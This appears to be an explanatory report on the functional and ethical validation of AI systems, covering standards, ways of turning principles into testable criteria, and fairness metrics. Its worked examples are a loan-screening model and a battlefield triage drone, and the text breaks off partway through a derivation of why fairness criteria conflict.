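# Ethical validation and functional validation of AI systems

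## What functional and ethical validation each check

Functional validation checks whether an AI system performs its intended task well enough in its intended setting. Ethical validation checks whether the system meets stated ethical principles, such as fairness, privacy or transparency, using criteria drawn from those principles. People run both checks before they rely on a system, and often again while it is in use. A hospital that wants software to read X-rays needs functional validation to find out how many fractures the software misses. It needs ethical validation to find out whether the misses are concentrated among certain patients, who else can see the images, and whether patients can find out that software read them.

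The term validation comes from engineering, where it is paired with verification. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes how engineers usually proceed. They specify what the system should do in given circumstances, verify that it does that, and then validate the requirements themselves by finding out whether the system they asked for is the one its users want. Engineers often shorten this to two questions, which Dennis also uses in *Evaluating Machine Ethics*: did we build the system right (verification), and did we build the right system (validation)?

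The difference between verification and validation matters a good deal for ethical requirements. Suppose a lender wants a model to screen loan applications and specifies that it must not use an applicant's postcode. Verification checks whether the postcode reaches the model. If it doesn't, the model passes, but its refusals may still be unfair, because income, employer and years at the same address can carry much of the same information. Validation checks whether excluding the postcode was the right requirement.

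Functional validation compares task results with a performance criterion. The tester picks a metric calculated from the results, such as the share of correct answers, and a threshold that separates a pass from a fail. Ethical validation also compares evidence with a criterion, but it draws on more kinds of evidence. The tester looks at the system's decisions and how they affect different people, how the developer handles personal data, and what users and regulators can learn from the documentation. The tester needs evidence beyond the system's behaviour because a model's answers might never reveal, for example, that its developer trained it on medical records without permission.

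In practice, evaluators rely heavily on behaviour. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, considers this a serious limitation. He wants evaluators of autonomous systems to examine how a system uses its knowledge to make decisions, and more documentation would not be enough for him. He suggests directions for developing methods for doing this, but does not yet have the methods.

### Where the principles come from

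Governments, research institutes and companies have all written ethical principles for AI. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI*, put the number of such frameworks at nearly one hundred, and find a degree of consensus among them. For their own review of 159 studies they adapted a list of seven from a Harvard University study that mapped the frameworks:

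- privacy
- accountability, so that someone identifiable answers for what the system does
- safety and security
- transparency and explainability, so that people know when an AI system affects them and can get its decisions explained
- fairness and non-discrimination
- human control, which Lu and colleagues gloss as a timely way to challenge the system's use or output
- the promotion of human values

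Agreeing on such a list is easier than using it, because a principle in this sense is a general commitment that does not by itself determine what to measure. Sifakis likewise complains that institutions that publish requirements for AI often supply no technical means of validating them. The next section covers how to turn a principle into a testable criterion.

The demands on a single system can also come from several sources at once. Charisi and colleagues name regulators and standards bodies, designers, who may build in ethical codes stricter than the regulations, and users, who may want to enter their own preferences. Official sources vary in how much they prescribe. The British standard BS 8611 identifies issues that call for an ethical decision but leaves the decisions open. Germany's transport ministry went further, announcing a basic policy for makers of self-driving cars that forbids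 the cars from classifying people by age or size.

### Two checks, four outcomes

In the hypothetical lending example, the lender tests the screening model on past loans and finds that it correctly predicts whether the borrower repaid or defaulted in 84% of cases. The lender had set the threshold at 80% beforehand, so the model passes its functional criterion.

Nobody can tell from the 84% figure which applicants the model gets wrong. The 16% of errors might be spread evenly over all applicants, or most of them might be rejections of people from one group who would have repaid. The lender needs a separate check to find out, and two checks with two possible results each give four possible outcomes.

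If the model passes both, the developer has grounds to go ahead, but only with this use and this sort of applicant. Lu and colleagues want new test cases whenever a requirement is added or the operating context changes, and moving the model from car loans to mortgages changes the context.

A model that passes functional validation but fails ethical validation is awkward to handle, because it works and somebody in the firm will want to use it. The developer has to find the fault. If it is in the model or its training data, the model could need retraining. Other faults are much easier to fix. For example, the refusals may be fair but refused applicants get no explanation, in which case the firm needs to write one. Whether the firm may use the model in the meantime depends on its release procedure, which a later section covers.

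A system can also do well on ethical criteria but fail functional validation. Suppose the lender replaced its model with a lottery. Every applicant would have the same chance, and the lender would need no personal data and could explain the method in one sentence. The lottery would therefore do very well on simple criteria for fairness, privacy and transparency. But it would be useless for lending, and it would give loans to people who cannot repay them. (One could object that this last harm is itself an ethical failure. This objection is part of a dispute over whether the two checks can be separated at all.) Good ethical results are no reason to deploy a system that does not do its job.

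A model that fails both checks may have only one fault. If the training data contain few young borrowers, the model may do badly overall because it does badly on the young. A single repair could then fix both failures, but the developer has to run both checks again to find out. The developer also needs to repeat both checks after a repair aimed at a single failure, because improving either accuracy or the evenness of errors can worsen the other.

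### What tells the tester the right answer

To mark an answer as right or wrong, a tester needs something to compare it with, which software testers call a test oracle. The oracle may be a recorded outcome, a rule, an expert's opinion or another model's answer.

The oracle for the functional test of the loan model is the lender's own repayment records, so two testers who look up the same loan will agree on whether the borrower repaid. The lender has no such record of whether a refusal was fair. Two testers can agree on every fact about an applicant and still disagree about whether refusing them was fair, because one thinks fairness means applying the same standard to everybody and the other thinks it should take account of why some applicants have thin credit histories.

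The contrast between functional and ethical validation is one of degree. The lender's records cover only people who received a loan, so they don't show whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Many other functional tasks also lack a good oracle; two editors may grade the same summary differently, for example. Some ethical tests do have a clear oracle. If the privacy criterion is that no applicant's file leaves the firm without written consent, the access logs and consent forms should be enough to check it. But the hard cases are more often ethical. Lu and colleagues mention a chatbot that lies to a person while haggling over a price, and note that culture could determine whether the lie is unethical. To specify the expected result, a tester has to decide which culture's standards to apply.

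Charisi and colleagues describe three forms in which people might write down ethical requirements, each of which could serve as an oracle. The first is a set of legal or formal rules. The second is a collection of example scenarios, each built to test a particular ethical choice. The third is a statistical envelope, a range within which the system's behaviour must stay over a large and possibly random set of test cases. All three rest on an earlier judgement, since someone had to write the rules, choose the scenarios or set the range.

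People have no shared way of making that judgement. Dennis, who works on machine ethics (the attempt to build systems that themselves reason about right and wrong), reports that the field has few standard examples and no widely expected benchmarks, so claims of success are hard to evaluate or compare. Two developers who each claim that their system behaves ethically may have tested it against different ideas of the right answer, whereas two lenders can run their models on the same loan records and see which predicts better.

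### Other names for the same checks

The vocabulary is unsettled, and a reader who goes to the literature will meet the same words with other meanings.

Acceptance testing is usually the last round of tests, which a customer uses to decide whether to accept a piece of software. Lu and colleagues define ethical acceptance testing as testing that detects ethics-related design flaws and verifies the ethical requirements. Their examples are testing for bias and checking whether a data pipeline has appropriate privacy controls. They ask the team to quantify the system's behaviour and to define testable acceptance criteria for each principle. The team may appoint a testing leader for each principle, and it should record who fixed which problem and how. It should also put the test cases themselves through an ethics assessment. Most of this is ethical validation, but the part that checks the system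 against its ethical requirements is verification, and Lu and colleagues do not try hard to separate the two.

The term "functional" can be confusing because software engineers also use it to classify requirements. Functional requirements concern what a system must do, and non-functional ones concern how well or how safely it does it. Lu and colleagues classify privacy, safety and security, fairness and human values as non-functional. They classify transparency, human control and accountability as functional because developers meet them by building functions that let people request an explanation, contest a decision or trace who was responsible. Testing the explanation feature is therefore functional testing in the engineers' sense, even though its purpose is ethical.

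In health care, "functional validation" already has a specific meaning. *AI Model Reporting Standards in Health Care* (Akhmad, Slob and colleagues, 2026) merges 25 reporting standards, which are checklists of what researchers should disclose about a medical AI model, into one list of 134 questions. Fourteen of them fall under "technical validation", which concerns how well the model performs on test data. The loan model's 84% would belong there. Another thirty fall under "functional validation", which concerns whether the model is effective, safe and worth its cost when clinicians use it on patients. The list has no separate stage for ethics, and it splits fairness between two headings other than functional validation. Questions about fairness, explainability and related risks are in a group called "Statements", next to items on licences and data sharing, while bias assessment and results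 for subgroups of patients count as technical validation.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC jointly publish models of software quality, which are the closest thing to an official vocabulary. Standard 25010 (ISO/IEC, 2023) defines nine characteristics of a good software product. The leading one is functional suitability, the capability to provide functions that meet users' stated and implied needs. The others include reliability, security and safety, but not ethics. A few sub-headings sound close to ethics but are narrower. "Accountability" belongs to security and means that one can trace an action to whoever performed it. "Inclusivity" means that people of various backgrounds can use the product, which is little help to a loan applicant, because the bank clerk is the one who uses the screening model.

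Ethical questions arise when evaluation moves from the product to its effects. A companion standard, 25019, covers quality in use, which is how far a system, in a specified context, meets the needs of everyone it affects, including people who never use it. ISO/IEC (2023) list evaluation items for ethics among the purposes of its quality-in-use model and acknowledge in the introduction that quality assurance has traditionally focused mostly on functional requirements.

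The standard written for AI, 25059, follows the same division. On the product side, ISO/IEC (2023) adjust functional correctness because people expect a certain error rate from machine learning, so the lender's threshold can sensibly be 80% rather than 100%. For quality in use, they add "societal and ethical risk mitigation". The note to this item covers six of the seven principles in Lu and colleagues' list, including fairness and privacy, and adds others such as respect for the rule of law. The missing principle, safety and security, has separate headings in 25010. Transparency appears on both sides.

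That item has "ethical" in its name, but the 2023 edition defines it only as the degree to which an AI system "mitigates potential risk to society". The draft second edition, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, on which voting closed in March 2026, refers instead to "potential societal or ethical risks". Neither definition comes with a metric or a threshold, so a lender who adopts the standard knows to evaluate fairness but still has to work out what to measure and how much unfairness is too much.

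## From an abstract principle to a criterion that can be tested

The lender has to make several decisions to turn "fairness" into something a tester can check. It first interprets the principle for this use and writes an ethical requirement, which states what the principle demands of this particular system. It then chooses an indicator, something observable that shows whether the system meets the requirement. Finally, it decides whether to score the indicator with a metric or a structured judgement (a fixed question that a named person answers from specified evidence), picks a threshold, and collects the evidence. Two competent teams can start from the same principle, make different decisions, and end up with criteria that pass different systems.

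ATRACT, a British military project, is a useful example because its researchers published their ethics work before they had finished the project. *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system* (Lee, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that helps medics with battlefield triage. The drone finds injured soldiers with thermal and visual cameras, gathers their vital signs, estimates how badly each is hurt, and sends the results to a medic, who decides whom to treat first. The team had not yet tested the drone when they published, and nobody will deploy this version. The project is therefore an example of how people write criteria, but it has not yet shown whether those criteria work.

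### Explicability on a battlefield

The UK Ministry of Defence has five ethical principles for AI: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The ATRACT researchers adopted these as a minimum and wrote a checklist that also draws on medical ethics and other AI guidelines. One of its headings is "Explicability", which they treat as a combination of traceability, intelligibility and justifiability.

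The ministry and the researchers have therefore already chosen which principles to include. Developers of a different product might well choose different ones. CORDIS's *Practical ethics for the AI age* reports on AIOLIA, a European project that develops ethics guidelines using real products. The emphasis was on accountability, transparency and avoiding bias in its professional use cases, and more on safety, well-being and the user's autonomy in its private ones.

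Some of the items under "Explicability" are ready for a tester and others are not:

| Checklist item | Can a tester check it as written? |
|---|---|
| An auditing system for the AI, from design to deployment | Partly. A tester can find out whether one exists, but the item sets no standard for a good one. |
| Descriptions of the data sources, algorithms, learning techniques, models and performance outputs | Yes, for their presence. Each description is either in the files or missing. |
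| Reasons for choosing those components | Partly. A tester can see that the reasons are there, but it takes an expert to judge whether they are good. |
| Those components must be "transparent" | No. Someone first has to decide who should be able to see them, and in how much detail. |
| Triage recommendations must be "explainable to the users" | No. The item needs a particular user, a time limit and a test of understanding. |
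| Traceable data and processes for reviewing how and why the drone made a recommendation | Nearly. A tester can pick past recommendations and try to retrace them, once someone decides how many and how closely. |

The easiest items to test concern paperwork, but nobody can yet test some of the others, including the one that matters most to a medic under fire.

Suppose two teams, one mostly army medics and the other mostly software engineers, set out to make "explicability" testable.

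The medics take explicability to mean that their colleagues can see at a glance why the drone ranked one casualty above another. The engineers are thinking about the inquiry after a soldier dies, so they take it to mean that an investigator can reconstruct the recommendation months later. Both readings are consistent with the checklist. Neither team has considered that the casualty might also have a claim to an explanation, and once the interpretation is fixed, nobody at later stages is likely to raise this.

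Next, each team writes a requirement. The medics want the display to show the two readings that contributed most to each ranking. The engineers want the system to store the sensor data, software version and output for every recommendation. Requirements like these specify what to build but not why, so a developer could satisfy the medics' wording with text too small to read in sunlight.

As their indicator, the medics choose whether a colleague who has looked at the display can explain the ranking. The engineers choose whether someone outside the project can re-run a recommendation from the stored files and get the same result. The medics' indicator doesn't test whether the display shows the model's actual reason for the ranking. If the model ranked a casualty by the look of the wound but the display shows his pulse, medics will report the pulse and the drone will pass.

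Both teams can express their indicator as a percentage, either the share of medics' answers that match the display or the share of recommendations that the outsider reproduces. A percentage is convenient, but it counts every misunderstanding equally, including one that leads a medic to pass over a dying patient. The medics could instead ask a panel of senior colleagues whether the panel would accept each explanation from a junior. This would catch the serious misunderstanding, but the panel's members may disagree.

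Somebody then has to set the threshold. Lee and colleagues name quantities that could have thresholds, such as time to triage, accuracy for different types of wound, and the operator's workload, but give no values.

The choice of evidence can also change the result. The medics' team might find that the same display passes in a classroom trial but fails in a field exercise with noise and simulated casualties. Lee and colleagues plan to use realistic simulated events. Evidence from real casualties is hard to get, because wounded people are rarely able to consent to the use of their images. The researchers also tried to generate the missing training images with AI, but the safeguards on large language models prevented them from producing pictures of wounds. They propose that the records of each round of testing show what the team tested, who did it, against which criteria, and what changed afterwards.

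The medics' criterion requires a clear display and the engineers' requires good stored records, so a drone with only one of these passes one criterion and fails the other, even though neither team has made a mistake.

### How hard practitioners find it

Teams do seem to struggle with this step in practice. A 2026 survey by Evans and Maris found that professionals' confidence varied across tasks and that they had particular trouble turning ethics requirements into design measures. Respondents wanted realistic cases to practice on and concrete tools for applying the principles. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) report the survey without figures in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, so it is hard to tell how large the problem is.

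Published guidance is often little help. *E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) cites earlier reviews which found that 75% of ethical frameworks contain only general principles with very little detail, and that more than 80% offer little or no information about practical application.

Prégent and Grinbaum designed a training course to fill this gap and piloted it in eleven sessions with 432 people, 250 of them engineering students at a single event. The others included ethics reviewers, AI researchers and policymakers. In most exercises, participants read about a fictional product, such as an AI companion for families, and look for ethical issues in it. They match each issue to one of seven standard requirements and choose up to eight measures from a long list. Many participants could spot a problem but struggled to choose a measure to address it. Some issues also changed during the discussion, so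 a privacy problem might end up as a well-being problem.

The groups diverged by profession, much like the two drone teams. Participants with legal training turned quickly to privacy and non-discrimination, while many engineers began with robustness and safety. Civil society representatives and policymakers often started with non-discrimination and well-being. Some groups agreed after comparing their reasoning, and others never did. The facilitators observed informally and did not measure anything, so this is weak evidence about how often teams diverge, but it shows that people given the same description and list of requirements can set different priorities.

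Sometimes a team decides that no measure is adequate. *European AI ethics in practice*, an article from THWS, a German university that takes part in AIOLIA, mentions a company that found no clear solution to its problem. The company changed direction and now works on assistance systems for adults only.

### Whether the number measures the principle

Suppose the medics find that 92% of answers match the display. How would they know that this has anything to do with explicability?

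Social scientists have long faced the question of how to measure abstract qualities such as intelligence, ideology and class. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) apply social science methods to computer systems. They call these qualities unobservable constructs, meaning that nobody can measure them directly and researchers have to infer them from what they can observe. For example, a researcher might use income to measure someone's socioeconomic status. This relies on an assumption about how income relates to status, which fails for a rich artist who earns little.

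Assumptions matter even for something as simple as height. Jacobs and Wallach write the $n$-th measurement of a person's height as

$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$$

where $h$ is the true height and $\epsilon_n$ is the error. If the errors average out to zero, the mean of many measurements approaches $h$. But suppose the figures come from dating websites. Men and women both exaggerate their height there, and men exaggerate more. Collecting more profiles won't fix this, because the errors don't average out to zero and they differ between the groups. The same goes for an ethics test that relies on records which are less accurate for some people than for others.

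The first thing to check is reliability, which is whether the measure gives similar results for similar inputs. Jacobs and Wallach concentrate on test-retest reliability, which is whether the result stays the same over time when the thing being measured has not changed. In one of their examples, a model that rated teachers gave a New York schoolteacher with over 26 years' experience 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, and it is very unlikely that his teaching changed that much. In another, the British benefits system Universal Credit measured a claimant's income over a one-month window. If two monthly wages of £1,000 fell into one window, the system treated the claimant as earning £2,000 a month. Its developers could have found the fault by moving the start of the window and checking whether the measured income stayed the same.

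A measure can be perfectly reliable and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which it captures the concept it is meant to capture, and Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of it. Here they are applied to the medics' 92%:

- Face validity: does the result look plausible? If the medics who scored 92% also complain that they can't follow the display, it doesn't.
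- Content validity: does the measure cover the whole concept and nothing else? This includes saying which understanding of a disputed concept the team has in mind, choosing the right things to observe, and combining them in the right way. The medics' score leaves out traceability entirely.
- Convergent validity: does it agree with other measures of the same concept that have already proved sound? Agreement with an unsound measure is worth little, because two measures with the same flaw will also agree.
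- Discriminant validity: does it pick up something else by accident? An experienced medic may guess the drone's reason from the wound, in which case the score partly measures experience.
- Predictive validity: does it predict related things that the team left out of the measure? Medics who understand the drone's reasons should be better at noticing when it is wrong.
- Hypothesis validity: does it support what people have good reason to believe about the concept? Explanations ought to be harder to follow under fire, for instance. (Jacobs and Wallach admit that the border with predictive validity is blurred.)
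- Consequential validity: what happens once people use the measure? Developers might start writing explanations that are easy to repeat, whether or not they are true.

Jacobs and Wallach insist that validity is always a matter of degree and that people have to argue for it, so nobody can declare a measure valid by ticking off a list of criteria.

### Disputes about metrics and disputes about values

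Fairness is harder to measure than socioeconomic status because people disagree about what it is. Jacobs and Wallach call it an essentially contested construct, meaning that people understand it in different ways that depend on context and sometimes conflict. They use this idea to reinterpret a well-known dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in American courts to score a defendant's risk of reoffending.

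Angwin and colleagues showed that COMPAS wrongly scored Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind it, answered that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. A tool usually can't satisfy both metrics, as the next section explains. According to Jacobs and Wallach, the two sides were measuring different things, because one understood fairness as an equal burden of errors and the other as a score that means the same for everybody. Choosing between these definitions means choosing between values. Many researchers treated the dispute as a technical one about which formula to use, and arguing in formulas hides the choice of values from the defendants it affects.

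In other disputes, according to Jacobs and Wallach, people share one understanding of a concept but disagree about how to measure it. A simple way to tell the two kinds apart is to ask whether the disagreement would remain even with perfect data.

Another example is the models that American health systems use to pick patients for extra care. Many of these models used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need. But Black patients had lower past costs than other patients with the same needs because they had less access to care, and in one model only 18% of the selected patients were Black. Given a perfect record of everyone's health needs, anybody who wanted to help the neediest would agree that the model selected patients poorly. The dispute over COMPAS, however, would continue even with a perfect record of who reoffended, as long as reoffending rates still differed between the groups.

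A single tool can provoke both kinds of dispute. COMPAS counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and whether arrests record crime well enough is largely a question about measurement. So I don't see the argument as a reason to stop working on metrics.

The two drone teams, though, disagree about values. No trial can settle whether explicability should serve the medic or the investigator. The teams can state which kind they are measuring, or measure both.

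### Methods for doing the translation

Several groups have tried to turn this work into a method. IEEE 7000, a standard that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published in 2021, mainly covers the earliest steps. An organisation that follows it describes how people will use the system, asks stakeholders which values are at stake, ranks those values, and derives requirements that it can trace back to them. It still has to choose its own metrics and thresholds. Lee and colleagues cite the standard on stakeholder engagement and traceability, but they wrote their own checklist.

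The VCIO model, which Hallensleben and colleagues published in 2020, breaks values down further, into criteria, indicators and observables. (Its "criteria" are closer to what this report calls ethical requirements.) Under the value of transparency, for example, one criterion is documentation of how the system operates. An indicator is a question, such as whether the developer has documented the system's characteristics, and the observables are up to seven possible answers, graded A to G. The assessor combines the grades step by step until each value has one letter, and the letters go on a label like the energy label on a fridge.

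*Implementing AI ethics* (Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand, 2025) adds principles between the values and the criteria of the VCIO model (values, criteria, indicators, observables), making it VPCIO. The paper's more interesting change concerns negative anchor indicators, which are conditions that a system has to meet. In the original model, a system fails such a condition only if it gets a G, the lowest grade. Martin and colleagues want the failing grade to depend on how the system is used, and they also ask how many of the levels above the indicator a failure should affect.

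They illustrate this with a robot that searches for radiological hazards. Suppose its protection against attacks gets a D, which counts as a failure for this robot. If the assessor combines the grades in the usual way, the robot still gets a B for the value of well-being. If the failure instead determines the grade for well-being, the robot gets a D. The evidence is the same in both cases, but a buyer who sees only the label would not know that someone had to choose how to combine the grades.

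Martin and colleagues developed the model around a real robot project, then tried it on software that swaps faces in photographs. But the failures they discuss are invented examples, so the model has not yet produced a measured result on either system.

E-LENS, the method of Zhou and Chen, comes from safety engineering and works backwards from what could go wrong. The team first names an ethical loss, such as being unable to explain a decision. It then identifies a hazard that could lead to the loss, such as wrong explanations, and the possible causes, such as an unsuitable explanation method or the wrong data. From these it derives constraints, design recommendations and finally requirements, each with a way of checking it. A demonstration is enough to show that the system displays explanations, but an algorithm has to calculate their faithfulness, a check that the medics' indicator lacked.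 An explanation is faithful if the factors it presents as important really are important to the model.

E-LENS is a web application that combines questionnaires with such algorithms. The supplier answers questions and submits evidence, and an ethics validator accepts each answer or sends it back with comments. A regulator then checks the result. Zhou and Chen describe how this would work for software that shortlists job applicants, but they report no scores or findings.

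E-LENS can also lose part of a constraint's meaning when turning it into a requirement. Under one constraint, the system must not give a wrong explanation, but the resulting requirement is only that it display how faithful its explanations are. A system could meet this requirement while displaying a very low figure. A separate constraint covers low faithfulness, but it depends on user satisfaction, which is a questionable way to judge whether an explanation is true.

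These methods make the choices visible, which is an advantage over a checklist filled in at the end. It would be useful to know whether they also lead different teams to similar choices. Neither Martin and colleagues nor Zhou and Chen had two teams apply their method separately to the same system, though this experiment would be easy to run.

### Why a threshold is an ethical choice

Setting a threshold is only partly a technical step. If 18 out of 20 medics explain the drone's ranking correctly, the score is 90%, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. A statistician can calculate how many medics the team needs to distinguish 90% from 80%, but not whether 90% is good enough.

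Whether an overall accuracy threshold is ethically acceptable depends on who suffers from the errors. Suppose a team requires a drone to assess 90% of wounds correctly, and six in seven casualties have limb wounds while the seventh is bleeding internally. A drone that assesses 95% of the limb wounds correctly but only 60% of the internal bleeding scores 90% overall, so it passes. It would probably fail if each type of wound had its own threshold. Whoever picks the single threshold has accepted, perhaps without noticing, much less accurate assessments for soldiers with internal bleeding.

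The strictest threshold is not always the most ethical. If a mediocre drone would still save some soldiers whom medics would otherwise reach too late, withholding it also leads to deaths.

Lee and colleagues point out that judgments of success also depend on the setting. In a fairly safe place, people might rate the whole system, medic included, as poor if five out of ten casualties die, while under enemy fire, saving one out of ten could count as a success. A fixed survival rate would therefore be a poor threshold. Comparing results with what medics achieve without the drone in similar conditions would be fairer, but much harder.

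Martin and colleagues make a similar point with their two cases. If face-swapping software does worse when one of the faces belongs to a person of colour, they think it could reasonably get a low grade for non-discrimination rather than fail, provided the label shows that grade. They consider it unacceptable for the robot to detect people of colour only half the time and others 95% of the time, since it may be looking for people whose lives are in danger. One could object that they are too lenient about the face-swapping software, but an engineer can't settle that objection by looking at the error rates, so the decision should belong to someone who answers to the people affected. That person should decide before the results come in, when it is less tempting to set the threshold just below the score.

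### What gets lost when teams count only what they can measure

Critics of turning ethical principles into testable criteria worry, with some evidence, that whatever can be measured will displace what can't. Jacobs and Wallach observe that most research on fairness in computer systems uses metrics that compare numbers between groups, partly because computer scientists can calculate them without looking beyond the system. They think such metrics could express at most one or two of four understandings of equal opportunity that the philosopher Richard Arneson describes. Measures also change behaviour. When American school districts rated teachers by their pupils' test scores, teachers had a reason to teach to the test.

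The same could easily happen with the drone. A script can check overnight whether stored recommendations are reproducible, while a trial with medics takes weeks to plan. A team that is running late will run the script and may well report the result as explicability.

Better metrics help only up to a point, and it is better to use qualitative criteria alongside them. A criterion must specify what the tester measures or judges, how, and what counts as a pass, but it doesn't need a number. For the drone, two senior medics from outside the project could read every explanation from a field exercise, and the drone would fail if either found one that would have led a medic to abandon a treatable casualty. This criterion is as definite as a percentage and closer to what people care about.

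Existing methods already combine measurement with written explanation or human judgement. ATRACT's checklist has a short quantitative part for basic compliance, followed by a longer questionnaire in which the team has to document its ethical reasoning. E-LENS asks suppliers for written answers as well as data. *A semi-automated software model to support AI ethics compliance assessment* (Cappelli and Di Marzo Serugendo, 2024) proposes software that checks a system's code against ethical principles, but a human still determines what is ethically acceptable.

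The most obvious problem with qualitative criteria is that judges disagree. Jacobs and Wallach leave agreement between judges out of their account of reliability because it matters less for quantitative measures, but they note that it plays a key role in qualitative ones. So the two medics should work separately and then compare their judgments. If they disagree because the question was vague, the team can rewrite it. Rewriting won't help if they disagree about how much a medic is entitled to know, and the team should then record the disagreement instead of averaging the two judgments.

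A questionnaire can also become a formality. Critics of ethics checklists say that people come to believe they have met a requirement because they have answered all the questions about it. Prégent and Grinbaum reply that their own checklist is deliberately incomplete and that they make groups argue over it. This is a good answer for a training course, where participants don't have to agree. In validation, somebody has to decide, and must be able to decide against the system. If the two senior medics find a dangerously misleading explanation, the drone should fail, even with its 92%.

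## Testing for fairness

The lender from the earlier example now wants to know whether its model is fair to two groups, A and B, who might be men and women, or people over and under 30. A tester treats 1,000 past borrowers as if they were new applicants and counts how many in each group the model would approve:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Would repay | 420 | 200 |
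| Would repay, and the model approves them | 378 | 160 |
| Would default, and the model approves them | 36 | 40 |

The model decides correctly for 842 people, or 84.2%. It approves 538 who would repay and refuses 304 who would default. It is correct for 87% of group A and 80% of group B. This gap is a warning sign, but accuracy combines two errors that harm different people. Refusing someone who would repay harms the applicant. Lending to someone who will default costs the lender money and can also leave the borrower with a debt they can't repay.

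### Five fairness criteria

Most fairness criteria separate these errors. In the formulas below, $Y=1$ means the applicant would repay, $\hat{Y}=1$ means the model approves the application, and $G$ is the applicant's group.

- Selection-rate ratio: the selection rate is the share of a group that the model approves, $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G)$. The tester divides the lower rate by the higher one, here $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B)\,/\,P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A)$, and wants a result close to 1.
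- Equal true positive rates: among people who would repay, the model approves the same share of each group, so $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G)$ is the same for A and B.
- Equal false positive rates: among people who would default, the model approves the same share of each group, so $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, G)$ is the same.
- Equal precision: among people the model approves, the same share of each group repays, so $P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G)$ is the same.
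- Individual fairness: similar applicants get similar scores, whatever their group. One way to write this is $|s(x)-s(x')| \le d(x,x')$, where $s$ is the model's score and $d$ is a measure of how much two applicants differ in ways that ought to matter.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines the group fairness criteria for COMPAS, an American tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. A false positive in COMPAS harms the defendant, because a positive result is a high-risk score. For the lender, a positive result is an approval, so applicants' complaints are usually about false negatives.

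Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2012, is appealing but hard to test because the result depends on $d$, the measure of how similar two people are. Suppose a woman took three years off work to raise a child and is otherwise just like a colleague who didn't. The model may score them differently if $d$ counts gaps in employment, but not if $d$ ignores such gaps. Whoever chooses $d$ therefore decides most of the ethical question before any testing begins.

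The group criteria need only counts, and they give these results:

| | Group A | Group B | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.69 | 0.50 | ratio 0.72 |
| True positive rate | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 apart |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.20 | equal |
| Precision | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.11 apart |

The model equalises false positive rates between the groups but nothing else. A tester who checked only those rates could honestly report no difference between the groups.

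It is unclear which group has the stronger complaint. The model rejects 20% of the good borrowers in group B and only 10% of those in group A, so it looks too strict with group B. But 20% of the people it approves in group B default, compared with 9% in group A, so it also looks too lenient with group B.

The same gap can look small or large depending on how the tester expresses it. The ratio of the true positive rates is 0.80/0.90, or 0.89, which seems fairly good. The ratio of the refusal rates among the same people is 0.20/0.10, so a good borrower in group B is twice as likely to be turned down. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) argues for comparing error rates by their ratio instead of their difference, the more common measure, partly because ratios remain meaningful when errors are rare. If a medical model misses 1 patient in 1,000 in one group and 4 in 1,000 in another, the difference is only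 0.003, but patients in the second group are four times as likely to be missed. The paper also points out that ratios fit the way some regulators write their rules.

### The four-fifths rule

The customary threshold for the selection-rate ratio is 0.8, which comes from American employment guidelines issued in 1978. If a hiring procedure selects people of one race, sex or ethnic group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate, federal agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. According to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), a smaller gap can also count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers and could be due to chance.

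The loan model's ratio of 0.72 is below the threshold, and chance can't plausibly explain a 19-percentage-point gap in selection rates in a test of this size. But a model that predicted repayment perfectly would have a slightly lower ratio, 0.71, because it would approve exactly the 70% of group A and the 50% of group B who would repay. A low ratio alone therefore doesn't show that the model is making unfair mistakes. It may reflect a real difference in repayment, though this difference may have an unfair cause, such as employers paying group B less for the same work.

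Under the guidelines, an employer can keep a procedure that has an adverse impact if it validates the procedure, for example by showing that the scores predict job performance. If two procedures are about equally valid, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact. A lender who followed the same logic would take the ratio of 0.72 as a reason to look for a model that predicts repayment equally well and has a higher one.

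*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes that researchers now use 0.8 well beyond hiring. New York City's bias-audit law uses the same ratio. But the figure was not based on anything about lending, so the lender needs its own reason for choosing it.

The rule is also losing legal support in the United States. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, the Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the guidelines' approach is inconsistent with Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026. The federal consumer finance regulator has removed disparate impact, the idea that a neutral-looking practice can be discriminatory because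 of its effects, from its lending rules. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) gives July 21, 2026 as the effective date and adds that courts may disagree with the regulator. Fewer American firms may therefore have a legal reason to calculate the ratio, though these changes don't affect whether a ratio of 0.72 is ethically acceptable.

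### Why the criteria conflict

The lender usually can't get a model that meets all the criteria.

Let $p$ be the share of a group that would repay, and let TPR and FPR be the true and false positive rates. Out of the whole group, the model approves a share $\text{TPR}\cdot p$ who will repay and a share $\text{FPR}\cdot(1-p)$ who will default. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both:

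$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR}\cdot p}{\text{TPR}\cdot p + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-p)}$$

Dividing the good loans by the bad ones makes the conflict easier to see:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

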